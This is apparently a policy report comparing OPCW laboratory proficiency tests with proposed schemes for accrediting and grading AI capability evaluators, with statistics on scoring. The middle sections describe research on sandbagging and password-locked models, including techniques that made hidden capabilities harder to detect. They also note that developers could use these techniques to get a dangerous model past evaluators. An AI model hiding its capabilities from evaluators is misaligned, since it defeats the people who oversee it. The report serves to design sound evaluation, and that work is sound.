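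Some existing standards cover related areas, but not AI evaluation itself. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories of all kinds, so an accreditation body could assess an AI evaluator against it. The assessors would have to judge whether the evaluator was competent at drawing out a model's hacking ability, for example, and there is no agreed account of what that requires. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, the processes a company uses to govern its use of AI. An auditor could meet it without ever having tried to draw better performance out of a model. Kalkar and colleagues also want a certification body to test individual evaluators under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard that the OPCW Laboratory follows.

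American legislators have gone ahead anyway, mostly by providing for "independent verification organizations", licensed private bodies that assess AI systems. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who admits evaluators | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No |
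| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Nobody specified | Yes, large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five in a pilot | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney General | No, the licence is voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Draft outlines audits twice a year |
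| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, large frontier developers, twice a year |

Illinois requires developers to use an auditor who is "competent" and financially independent of them. No authority designates auditors, so the developer will presumably be the first to decide who is competent, and it has an obvious reason to prefer somebody undemanding. California has an authority that approves evaluators, but developers don't have to use them. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, though an evaluator could meet the last requirement with a good checklist and still be poor at elicitation. A companion California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

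As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of these measures makes an evaluator's status depend on a graded test. Ohio's bill comes closest to the OPCW's idea that competence can lapse, because the state could revoke a licence when the holder's methods become obsolete. The state would still need a way to detect obsolete methods.

Kalkar and colleagues propose starting with technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and quality management, which can be verified now, and adding validated methods as they appear. A designating body would review samples of each evaluator's work, and serious or repeated deficiencies would pause new assignments. This pause is close to OPCW suspension, but the evidence behind it is weaker, because a report shows an evaluator's settings better than the quality of its prompting. With a reference model, the organiser would at least know that somebody else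 had got better performance from the same model than the evaluator did.

They also want the body that designates evaluators to conduct no evaluations itself, to avoid a conflict of interest. This would be a problem for CAISI if it both tested models and licensed others to test them, and for any international scheme in which the leading institutes set the tests.

### One designation or one for each field

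The OPCW runs separate programmes for environmental samples, such as soil and water, and for biomedical samples, and a laboratory may join one or both (OPCW, 2025). Biomedical work needs more sensitive instruments and experience with biological materials, so an A for soil is weak evidence of a laboratory's skill with blood.

The same is probably true of AI. A team that gets models to break into computers needs to know about hacking tools, long attempts and large budgets. A team that tests whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen needs biologists who can tell a useful answer from a merely plausible one. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger budget helped in expert mathematics but hardly at all in clinical reasoning, so the habits an evaluator learned in one subject could be wrong for another.

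Kalkar and colleagues therefore want designation to cover defined categories of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a slightly different design, a single accreditation programme with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. The programme is meant for private auditors who examine a developer's whole safety practice, but it would suit national evaluators quite well. Prompting models, training them further and handling confidential ones are useful skills in every field, so one general entry test could cover them, followed by separate tests in hacking and biology.

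The drawback is that each field then has its own, smaller pool of evaluators. Some countries would have an evaluator for hacking but none for biology, and would have to rely on others' findings about biological risks. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators form a consortium when none has all the expertise needed, with one lead organisation accountable. States could also form consortia, though two rival states would be unlikely to form one together.

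### How strict the bar should be

The OPCW can apply its rule because it has plenty of laboratories. With four suspended, it still had 25 to choose from, and it needs only two for each sample. An AI scheme might start with only three or four evaluators in each field.

Suppose an evaluator gets an A in 80 percent of its tests, a B in 10 percent and something worse in the rest, and that each result is independent of the others. The chance that its last three grades satisfy the OPCW rule is

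$$0.8^3 + 3 \cdot 0.8^2 \cdot 0.1 = 0.704$$

so this fairly good evaluator would be suspended about 30 percent of the time. With three such evaluators in a field, fewer than two would be available about 21 percent of the time. If the rule instead required any two As in the last three tests, whatever the other grade, each would be available about 90 percent of the time and the shortage would occur only about 3 percent of the time. (The percentages are invented to show the effect.) In practice bad grades may bunch together. All seven grades below B in the March 2026 table come from two consecutive rounds, although three laboratories account for six of them. If one hard round could suspend several evaluators at once, shortages would be more common than this arithmetic suggests.

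A looser rule admits evaluators who sometimes miss things. This matters less when two evaluators test the same model and the higher score counts, because a weak evaluator can't lower the other's score. When a single evaluator decides, its mistake becomes the official result. A scheme could therefore reasonably start with the looser rule if it always used two evaluators this way, and tighten the rule as more evaluators qualified. Brundage and colleagues, writing about private auditors, list rapid growth without loss of quality among the most urgent challenges.

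A small pool of evaluators has drawbacks even when all its members are excellent. Kalkar and colleagues report that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the contractors those companies hire. They cite a warning that people with shared networks and similar ideas about AI risk could form a "monoculture". If this group designed a strict test, it might select for people who elicit capabilities the way the group does. An outsider with a better but unfamiliar method should pass easily if the organiser grades only how much capability it elicits, but could fail if the organiser also grades whether it followed the approved procedure.

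## Making test models whose true capability is known

To grade evaluators by how much capability they elicit, an organiser has to know beforehand how much the test model has. Nobody can add a known amount of hacking skill to a language model the way a laboratory adds a chemical to soil, but researchers have come fairly close by hiding a skill that a model already had.

### How a laboratory prepares the samples

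The OPCW coordinates each round, but designated laboratories volunteer for much of the work. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples for the fifty-eighth test and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results, according to the OPCW. The OPCW Laboratory can also prepare samples, as it did for an October round described in Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. Participants know who prepares the samples. Before one test, for example, the OPCW (2022) announced that an Australian defence laboratory would make them and ship them directly to the other laboratories.

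The preparing laboratory agrees the contents of a test with the OPCW. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), an American designated laboratory, prepared the sixteenth test in 2004, it agreed the scenario, the spiking chemicals and the background chemicals with the OPCW in advance (LLNL, 2005). Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory prepared the fifty-sixth test. It designed scenarios that imitated the investigation of a suspected chemical release and spent months checking the quality of the samples, according to Wired-Gov.

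According to Konopski and colleagues, a typical set has three samples containing four to nine spiking chemicals in total. Concentrations range from 1 to 50 parts per million, so a kilogram of soil might contain a hundredth of a gram of a spiking chemical. The preparer often adds diesel fuel or polyethylene glycols to obscure it.

Laboratories have no fixed list of chemicals to learn. Blum and Mamidanna (2014), in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, point out that a single entry in the treaty's schedules covers an infinite number of compounds, and that some spiking chemicals appear in no database of measurements. None of the seven spiking chemicals in the fifty-eighth test was a weapon. They included thiodiglycol, which forms when sulfur mustard breaks down in water. Laboratories can therefore practise finding evidence of a weapon without always handling one, though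 organisers have also used intact agents.

### The compound that the library got wrong

Most laboratories first run an extract through a gas chromatograph, which separates the compounds, and then through a mass spectrometer, which breaks each compound into charged fragments. The masses of these fragments form a pattern called a spectrum, and software searches a library of known spectra for the closest match. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Livermore's chemists did this in the fifty-fourth test, which ran from October 2023 to March 2024.

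One of the solid samples contained an unknown compound. The library's best match was 2-hydroxyethyl vinyl sulfone, with a high match score and a stated probability of 85 percent. Livermore's chemists then made that compound and ran it through the same instruments. It took a different time to pass through the chromatograph and had a different spectrum, so it couldn't be the compound in the sample.

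Other measurements showed that the unknown had the same formula as the library's answer, so the chemists considered another compound with the same atoms in a different arrangement, a ring called 1,4-oxathiane 4,4-dioxide. They also made that compound, by treating a related chemical with hydrogen peroxide, and this time everything matched. The library still returned the wrong name when they searched it for the spectrum of the compound they had just made, because the library entry was faulty.

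The correct compound is a breakdown product of sulfur mustard, so laboratories are supposed to report it. If Livermore had reported the library's answer, it would have named a chemical that wasn't in the sample and failed the test. The chemists had to do this within the 15 days of the test. Many reference compounds aren't for sale, so laboratories often have to make them during the test, according to *Synthesis of reference compounds in the 36th OPCW Proficiency Test*, an account of an earlier round by FFI, a Norwegian defence institute.

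### What the organiser has to know

The OPCW could mark Livermore's answer without repeating any of this work, because it knew what the preparer had put in. It also needs to know what the preparer left out. Algeria's laboratory correctly identified six of the seven spiking chemicals in the fifty-seventh test and still failed, because it also reported a compound that the OPCW (2025) classed as a false positive. (This may be why it was off the list of designated laboratories by March 2026.)

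The published answers aren't perfect. For the fifty-fourth test, the OPCW (2024) listed the compound that Livermore worked so hard on as plain 1,4-oxathiane, which is a different chemical. Koester and colleagues report that the evaluators accepted the dioxide, so somebody probably shortened the name by mistake. The same list marks another chemical only as "Withdrawn from test", with no reason given. An error in one item need not ruin a test, because the organiser can drop that item and use the others.

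An AI evaluator with a weak method is in much the same position as a chemist with an 85 percent match, because its score looks plausible. The organiser needs separate evidence that the model can do better, and could get it in at least four ways.

### Hiding a skill behind a password

The closest equivalent of spiking a sample is to train a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this with fairly small models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone without the password would see a weak model, while the researchers could use the password to measure its true capability.

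They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions, each with about 3,700 to 15,400 problems. They mainly used fine-tuning, which means training the model further, here on examples of good answers. On tasks that needed long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because each answer gives the model so little to learn from.

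Two results are less encouraging. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but still fell short of its own score with the password. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, even good examples never brought the model up to its password score. Greenblatt and colleagues think the model couldn't imitate those examples well. They could recover most of the skill by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and researchers reward the good ones, but only if the examples they started with, though poor, were good enough.

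Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the problem harder by having people try to defeat the evaluators. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability. Staff from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic split into teams of three or four. A red team prepared five models, two of them locked and three harmless, and a blue team had to work out which were which.

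The rules for the red team are close to what an organiser of proficiency tests would need. A locked model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one set of tasks, and the difference had to be repeatable and statistically significant. The password could not contain any help with the task. A harmless model could score no more than five points below the model it came from. Red-team members could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. These habits were distractions for the blue team, much as fuel oil in a sample interferes with a chemist's analysis.

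The blue team first had 160 hours of staff time and could study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one locked model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. It then got another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models on up to sixteen worked examples, and it classified two of the five correctly.

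Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every locked model. The blue team still struggled to detect the locks because the same treatment sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that anyone had hidden anything. A proficiency test for elicitation would measure only whether evaluators reached the higher score, and by that measure those who could fine-tune did very well.

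### What a locked model would test

Let $L$ be the score of a locked model without the password, $K$ its score with the password, and $E$ the score that an evaluator obtains. The share of the hidden skill that the evaluator recovered is

$$R = \frac{E - L}{K - L}$$

If the model scores 20 percent when locked and 60 percent with the password, an evaluator that reaches 50 percent has recovered three quarters of the 40 points the organiser hid. The organiser can also easily write new tasks of the same kind, run the model on them with the password, and have a new value of $K$ the same day.

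The main weakness is that the test might be too easy for evaluators who are allowed to train the model and too hard for those who aren't. If training on one worked example removes the lock, every evaluator that has read Taylor and colleagues will get full marks, and the grades won't distinguish excellent teams from adequate ones. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model trained to hide a skill may be easier to elicit than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to. Both of their locked models came from a single base model, and their tasks had clear correct answers, unlike much of an evaluator's work in hacking or biology.

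An organiser could make the test harder by locking a skill for which evaluators can write only mediocre examples, or none. This would also be realistic, since an evaluator may one day have to test a model that is better than any human at the task. The evidence is mixed on whether examples from other tasks would help. Taylor and colleagues found that examples from tasks on which the model wasn't holding back did not unlock the tasks on which it was. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one group of locked problems did unlock another, probably because they taught the model to stop imitating a weaker model.

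An organiser could lock a skill that isn't dangerous, such as ordinary programming, as the OPCW can spike a sample with something less harmful than a nerve agent. But a team that recovers programming skill may lack the knowledge to recover skill in designing pathogens, so the organiser would have to decide whether to lock the dangerous skill itself. If it did, somebody would have to hold a model with that skill and send copies to evaluators abroad.

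### Older models, pooled scores and training to a level

An organiser could instead use a model that everyone once underestimated. The best score for a model tends to rise after its release as evaluators learn better prompts and tools, and the organiser can take the highest score it can repeat as the reference value. One advantage is that nobody built the underperformance in. McFadyen and colleagues' work on token budgets could supply cases.

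Good cases are scarce, however. Greenblatt and colleagues built locked models partly because researchers knew of only a few natural failures of elicitation. In one of their examples, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A known case also comes with a published remedy, so an evaluator could pass by looking it up. The organiser could avoid this by doing its own unpublished work on an older model, but at the earlier figure of about $10,000 for one configuration with 50 million tokens per attempt, trying twenty configurations would cost about $200,000. The techniques that work on an old model also may not be the ones that matter now, as the findings on token budgets suggest.

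Another possibility is to give the same model to several strong evaluators and pool their results. An average would be the wrong way to do it, because mistakes in elicitation mostly push scores down. The organiser should take the highest score, since one evaluator's success shows that the model can do it. But scores also vary by chance, and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose that three evaluators are equally good and that chance alone moves each score by a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be

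$$0.85 \times 4 \approx 3.4$$

points too high, and with five evaluators it will be about 4.7 points too high. The organiser can correct this by running the winner's method again and using only the new score.

The incentives are harder to correct. The evaluators that set the standard would also have to meet it, and a strong one might withhold its best method if a rival would learn it. A state whose own models were close to a capability threshold would welcome a low standard. Three friendly institutes that share staff and techniques might also agree closely on a score that is too low, which is the danger of the "monoculture" that Kalkar and colleagues describe.

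The organiser could also invent a task that appears nowhere on the internet, train a model on it from scratch, and measure the model's score as training goes on. Since the organiser would control all the training data, it would know that the model had learned the skill only from that data. Greenblatt and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They locked models that they had trained from random starting values and got broadly the same results as with their other models.

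Training a model from scratch on an invented task would also let the organiser save copies at several stages and send out perhaps four of them without labels. An evaluator that gave the same score to an early copy and a much better late one would have missed something, even if nobody knew the highest possible score for either. But an invented task small enough to train from scratch won't resemble a real one such as breaking into a bank. Measuring each copy's skill also brings back the original difficulty, because somebody has to elicit the skill to measure it. The harmless models in Taylor and colleagues' game had measured levels too, and some of them improved with a little extra training.

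### Reused items and leaked tasks

The OPCW often reuses its spiking chemicals. Thiodiglycol appeared in both the fifty-seventh and the fifty-eighth tests. The fifty-eighth also reused two chemicals from the fifty-fourth, including the dioxide that the library had misidentified. Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues (2025), in *History of Organophosphorus Compounds*, count 376 spiking chemicals over 55 tests, about seven per test, so their total probably includes repeats. Norman and Johnson (2017), in *A review of spiking chemicals*, covered the first 40 tests and identified the chemicals that organisers had used several times, adding that they did not mean to provide "an easy route to pass".

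Reusing a chemical apparently doesn't give laboratories an advantage. Benzilic acid was in the fifty-fourth test, where five of the six laboratories that got a B missed it, including Livermore and the British laboratory. It was used again three rounds later, and at least six of the sixteen laboratories that submitted reports failed to find it or to support the finding with enough data. Brazil's naval laboratory had trouble with it both times. Knowing that a chemical might be present doesn't help much if the laboratory can't get a clear signal from it in dirty water.

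A reference model would lose its value much faster. Once an evaluator learns the password or the prompt that works, it can score full marks without any skill, and it can recognise the same model by comparing files. Even a new lock might not be enough if the organiser started from a public model, as Taylor and colleagues did with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. That was a sensible choice for research, but in a proficiency test, an evaluator that recognised the model could look up its normal scores and know roughly what it was expected to find. The organiser would need an unpublished base model, or at least a skill that the public version lacked. Old reference models could still be used for practice, and Taylor and colleagues have published theirs.

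The tasks can also leak. If the answers were in the reference model's training data, its password score would partly measure memory. An evaluator that wrote fresh tasks would measure a lower score and lose marks, even though its test was better. Writing the tasks after the model's training has ended solves this, but evaluators also use other models. The worked examples in Taylor and colleagues' game came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. If such a model had been trained on the test tasks, its examples could pass the answers to the model under test.

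Greenblatt and colleagues kept 20 percent of each set of problems for the final measurement and used separate problems to lock and unlock the models. An organiser could do the same by giving evaluators practice tasks, asking them to hand back the model they trained along with its prompts and tools, and running it on tasks that no evaluator had seen. But the evaluators would have to give the organiser their best methods, and a government might refuse to allow this if a rival's citizens worked for the organiser.

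### What the preparer learns

An OPCW preparer can't sensibly take the test it has made, so it gets an A for the round if its work is good, as the South Korean laboratory did in March 2026. The OPCW Laboratory applies the same logic to its own staff. In the test that Konopski and colleagues describe, the chemist who usually took part in the laboratory's parallel analysis stayed out of it because he had been present when the preparer added the chemicals.

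Credit for preparing samples makes sense in chemistry because the preparer has to analyse them to check their quality. In AI, preparing test models and evaluating them are less alike. The red team in Taylor and colleagues' game had to make models that were hard to see through, and doing this well doesn't show that its members could have seen through another team's models. An AI scheme should probably excuse a preparer from the round without giving it a grade.

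The preparer would also learn how to hide a model's abilities, which is more useful than knowing a password. The red team found that locked models were harder to detect when it trained them to copy a real weaker model than when it trained them on the answers of a model told to do badly. It also found that copying the weaker model's probabilities for each word helped further. A developer could use the same techniques to get a dangerous model past a rival's evaluator. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this kind of cheating to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. If the job rotated among states, as it does at the OPCW, each state would get paid practice at hiding a model's abilities from the others.

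Both research groups published their methods, so a competent developer can learn the basics without joining any scheme. That isn't true of the newest techniques, so it would be safer for the secretariat's own staff to build the models, though this would concentrate more work and more secrets in one place. It would also spare an evaluator from having to run a model built by a rival government on its own computers.

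### Whether a true value exists

Each of these reference values is still only a lower bound on what the model can do. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definitions, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit it. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the skill itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

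A government whose evaluator had failed could argue that the organiser had marked the evaluator against a number that nobody can claim is the true one, and strictly speaking it would be right. A password doesn't remove the problem, because the score with the password is also just a score that somebody obtained.

But to fail an evaluator, the organiser doesn't need the true value. Let $T$ be the best score that the model could reach and $K$ the reference value. Since somebody has actually obtained $K$, it can't be above $T$, apart from chance. An evaluator that scores $E$ has therefore missed

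$$T - E \geq K - E$$

If a model is known to be able to score $K = 60$ and the evaluator gets a score of $E = 50$ from it, the evaluator missed at least 10 points. If better methods later show that the model could have scored 90, the evaluator missed 40. An evaluator that got 60 would have met the standard while missing 30 points. The test can therefore pass an evaluator that should have failed, but not the reverse.

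This argument holds only if the evaluator could have reached $K$ under the conditions it was given. A reference value obtained with 50 million tokens per attempt is unfair to an evaluator limited to 10 million. Locked models have a similar problem, because the organiser has the password and the evaluator doesn't. In Greenblatt and colleagues' task of explaining mistakes in code, the model certainly had the skill, but fine-tuning on good examples never recovered all of it. An organiser that required the full password score would have failed evaluators for missing a score that the researchers couldn't reach either.

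The organiser also needs to know what score people can reach without the password. Some of its own staff, who don't know the password or how the preparer built the lock, should try the model first with the same budget and tools as the evaluators. The pass mark should be no higher than the score they reach. The OPCW Laboratory's parallel analysis has a similar purpose, and in the test of 2000 its chemists used only the laboratory's routine equipment.

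The organiser must also be able to defend its value to a government that would prefer not to believe it. The four kinds of reference model differ a good deal in this respect:

| Reference model | What the organiser could show | What the government could still object |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | The password, so that anyone with the model can repeat the score | Real models don't hide skills in this way |
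| Older model | The method behind the best score | The method is out of date or too expensive |
| Pooled score | Records from the evaluators that did best | Those evaluators belong to its rivals |
| Model trained to a level | The training data and the score at each stage | The invented task is nothing like the real one |

The locked model is probably the best place to start, because a dispute about its score would take an afternoon to settle. The objections are about whether it tests the right skill, and an organiser could partly answer them by including an older model in the same round.

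The lower-bound objection is still a strong reason not to read too much into a pass. An evaluator that reaches $K$ has matched the best methods the organiser knows, but an attacker outside the scheme may know a better one. A common standard below the true maximum may be good enough for two rival states that mainly want to be sure neither evaluator is falling behind the other. But a government deciding whether a new model is safe to release needs to know how far below the maximum the standard is, and it cannot learn that from any reference model.

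## Running a test round and scoring it

Once the samples are ready and their contents are known, the organiser must grade each laboratory's report in a way that the laboratory's government will accept. The fifty-eighth round, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, was fairly ordinary. An AI round could copy much of its procedure, but the grading is harder to copy because a chemical is either in the soil or not, while an AI score is an estimate with a margin of error.

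### From nomination to published grades

The OPCW called for nominations on 16 July 2025 and gave governments until 26 September to return a form signed and sealed by their national authority. Laboratories that had made mistakes in their last test had to report what went wrong by the same date to take part.

By the deadline, 25 states had nominated 32 laboratories, according to the OPCW. Of these, 25 took the test for a grade and five took it as an ungraded trial. The other two were the South Korean and Spanish laboratories that prepared the samples and helped to evaluate the results. The preparer planned to send the samples on 24 October. Each laboratory's 15 days begin when it receives the samples, so a slow delivery does not reduce its working time.

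Participants receive two sets of three items, according to *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024), a set of slides by the head of a Turkish laboratory. Each set contains the sample, a clean blank and a control to which the preparer has added separate control chemicals. At Livermore, about 20 scientists work long days for two weeks on a round, according to Forensic Magazine. In the forty-eighth test, in 2020, they received hand sanitiser and body oil, supposedly from two poisoning victims. Both contained many ordinary ingredients that behaved much like some of the target chemicals.

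The Secretariat discussed the preliminary results of the fifty-eighth test with the participants on 10 February 2026 and gave them two weeks to comment and to accept or dispute their grades. The Spanish laboratory submitted its final review only three days after the meeting, so the Secretariat presumably handled any later comments itself. In the two previous rounds, the assisting laboratory took about two weeks. The Director-General published the results on 19 March, listing each laboratory by name with its grade and the chemicals for which it lost points.

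It took almost five months to grade 15 days of analysis and publish the results. Leading developers release models about every two months, so an AI scheme on this timetable would be grading skills that evaluators had last needed two models earlier.

### What counts as an identification

A laboratory gets no credit for naming a chemical unless its report proves that the chemical is present. Under the OPCW's 1998 procedure, which the Secretariat has since revised, evaluators could use only what was in the report. They could not accept late corrections or ask a laboratory to explain an unclear passage. The Secretariat replaced the laboratories' names with code numbers and asked participants to write in English so that the language wouldn't identify them.

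The code numbers probably matter a good deal, because states that distrust each other take turns evaluating. A Chinese military laboratory evaluated the forty-eighth test, in which Livermore got an A. The OPCW's schedule assigns the fifty-ninth test to another Chinese laboratory and the sixtieth, whose samples are due to go out on 16 October 2026, to Livermore.

Under the 1998 procedure, a laboratory that relied on a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer had to submit its measurements of the sample and of the blank, along with a reference spectrum from a pure specimen, a library or a reasoned interpretation. The compound had to pass through the chromatograph within 20 seconds of the time an authentic specimen took, and its peak had to be more than five times as strong as the background noise. A different technique then had to give a consistent answer. The assisting laboratory also had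 to analyse the samples itself, so it knew from experience how hard each chemical was to find.

An AI evaluator would need to report equivalent evidence for each task it says the model solved. This could include the full record of the attempt, the settings, the final answer and enough detail for the organiser to rerun the attempt. The equivalent of the blank would be a task that nobody can solve honestly, such as writing a program that must meet two contradictory requirements. If an evaluator reports a success on it, either the model cheated or the scoring is broken. The control could be an easy task that even a clumsy set-up gets right, which would show that the evaluator's software works.

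Checking these reports would take a lot of work. If a model may use 50 million tokens on each of 100 tasks, one participant's records could run to five billion tokens. The assisting evaluator's staff could read only a small part of that. They would have to use another model to search the rest, and that model would sometimes miss things.

### The grades

Under the OPCW's 1997 criteria, a laboratory gains one point for each chemical it correctly identifies and loses one for each it misses. The grades for a test with seven spiking chemicals are as follows.

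| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | All seven identified with sufficient data |
| B | Six |
| C | Four or five |
| D | Three or fewer |
| F | A chemical reported that is not there, or a report that is late or missing |

A laboratory that identifies four chemicals scores $4 - 3 = 1$, and one that identifies three scores $3 - 4 = -1$, so the boundary between a C and a D separates positive scores from negative ones. A false negative is a spiking chemical that the laboratory either failed to find or found but did not support with enough data. Both kinds reduce the score by the same amount.

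Bekiroğlu Ataş also lists a report with no accepted chemicals as a failure, but the OPCW doesn't seem to apply this rule. In the 58th test, a Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals, got credit for none and received a D.

A laboratory that reports a false positive fails the whole test, however many correct answers it has, probably because the same mistake in a real investigation could help to accuse a state of using a chemical weapon. Suppose a laboratory has proved six chemicals and thinks it has found the seventh. Because of this rule, it should report the seventh only if it is nearly certain. It gets a B if it leaves the seventh out and might get an A if it includes it, but if it is wrong it gets an F. A designated laboratory that gets an F also receives no real samples until it has finished at least three more tests.

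The standard for misses is strict too. As Bekiroğlu Ataş puts it, a designated laboratory can miss only one spiking chemical in three consecutive tests. With seven chemicals per test, that is one in 21. If a laboratory has a 95 percent chance of proving each chemical, and the chances are independent, the probability that it meets the standard is

$$0.95^{21} + 21 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 0.72$$

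To meet the standard 95 percent of the time, the laboratory would have to prove the presence of more than 98 percent of the chemicals. Many chemistry laboratories do roughly this well. AI evaluation has no obvious equivalent, since nobody expects an evaluator to get a model to complete every task.

### The chemical that everyone found

In the fifty-eighth test, 12 of the 25 graded laboratories got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D, and none failed.

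One compound, N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, did the most damage. Nine of the 13 laboratories without an A lost credit for it, including five of the eight that got a B. Yet all 25 had reported it. The nine lost the point because their data weren't good enough, and the published note doesn't go into what was missing. The whole round went this way. Laboratories lost 28 identifications between them, and in 23 of those cases they had named the right chemical. (Strangely, a Malaysian defence laboratory that got credit for only one chemical got it for this one.)

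In earlier rounds the problem was finding the chemicals at all. In the fifty-sixth test, according to the OPCW, 16 of the 23 laboratories that submitted a report missed N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide, and only the other seven got an A. The next test, six months later, included a close relative, N-methyl-N-propylethanimidamide. According to the OPCW's results, 11 laboratories missed it, and seven of those 11 had also missed the first compound.

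Those seven should each have sent in a remedial report between the two tests. The report must state the cause of the problem and what the laboratory has done about it. If the remedy fails, the 1997 criteria allow the Director-General to reconsider the laboratory's certification. Some remedies evidently work, since one of the Indian laboratories that missed the first compound identified the second. But at least until the next test, the OPCW can more easily check that a laboratory has written a report than that it has fixed the problem.

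The grades also depend on how hard the round happened to be.

| Round | Graded laboratories | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty-sixth | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Fifty-seventh | 17 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Fifty-eighth | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Different laboratories enter different rounds, so the totals alone are weak evidence. Of the 11 laboratories graded in both of the last two rounds, nine went up by one letter and two stayed the same. When so many improve by the same amount, the more likely explanation is that the earlier test, the fifty-seventh, was harder, though the laboratories may have learned from their mistakes. In the forty-eighth test, 19 of 22 laboratories got an A. The published rules don't adjust for difficulty, so a laboratory can lose its standing partly because it entered a harder round.

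Poland's suspended laboratory took the fifty-eighth test as an ungraded trial and proved the presence of all seven chemicals. Because its participation was ungraded, it did not receive an A that would have counted towards lifting its suspension.

The organiser of an AI test round could adjust for task difficulty more easily by comparing each evaluator's score with the score the best known methods get from the same model on the same kind of task. Hard tasks would lower both scores.

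### Joint tests by the AI institutes

The closest thing to such a round so far is a series of joint testing exercises by a network of government institutes. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

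Three institutes ran the first exercise in 2024, on an open model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, multilingual ability and tendency to make things up, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The second exercise tested how well the safeguards of two open models held up in ten languages. The third, which Seah and colleagues describe, tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. It covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, as well as the hacking exercises discussed earlier.

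These exercises had no reference value, so they resemble the early trial rounds of a proficiency scheme more than the graded ones. The choice of model might also have hidden differences in skill between teams. A graded round using a model that barely responds to a larger budget, such as one of the models in the hacking exercises, might have given every team a similar mark, including teams that would have done badly with a newer model.

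To grade the institutes, an organiser would therefore need a reference model that performs better when elicited well, and enough tasks to tell a real difference from luck.

### What a ten-point gap is worth

Suppose the organiser, using the best known methods, gets a reference model to solve 60 of 100 tasks, and a participant gets it to solve 50 of 100. Each drew their tasks separately from the same large pool and tried each task once. Can the organiser conclude that the participant is worse?

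Each score would have come out a little differently with another 100 tasks. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, its square is $p(1-p)/n$. The squares add when one independent score is subtracted from another, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = \sqrt{0.0049} = 0.07$$

or 7 points. The gap of 10 points is therefore $10/7 \approx 1.4$ standard errors. By the common 5 percent convention, a gap counts as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in one direction or the other, only 5 percent of the time. Two equally good evaluators would differ by 10 points or more in about 15 percent of rounds like this one. So the organiser can't conclude much.

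How many tasks would it need? Suppose the participant really is 10 points worse and the organiser wants an 80 percent chance of noticing. The measured gap will vary around 10 points, so it isn't enough for 10 points to equal 1.96 standard errors, since the measured gap would then fall short half the time. In a normal distribution, 80 percent of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the average. The true gap must therefore be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors, which means that the standard error can be at most about 3.6 points. Solving for the number of tasks gives

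$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

for each side. With only 100 tasks the organiser would notice the gap about 30 percent of the time. To notice a gap of 5 points just as reliably as one of 10, it would need about 1,530 tasks each, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

The organiser can reduce these numbers in two ways. It can run the reference model on thousands of tasks before the round, so that the reference score is almost exact. Only the participant's score is then subject to chance, and about 200 tasks are enough to detect a 10-point gap. It can also decide in advance to test only for shortfalls, since an evaluator that beats the reference value deserves no penalty. This change alone reduces the original 385 tasks to about 303.

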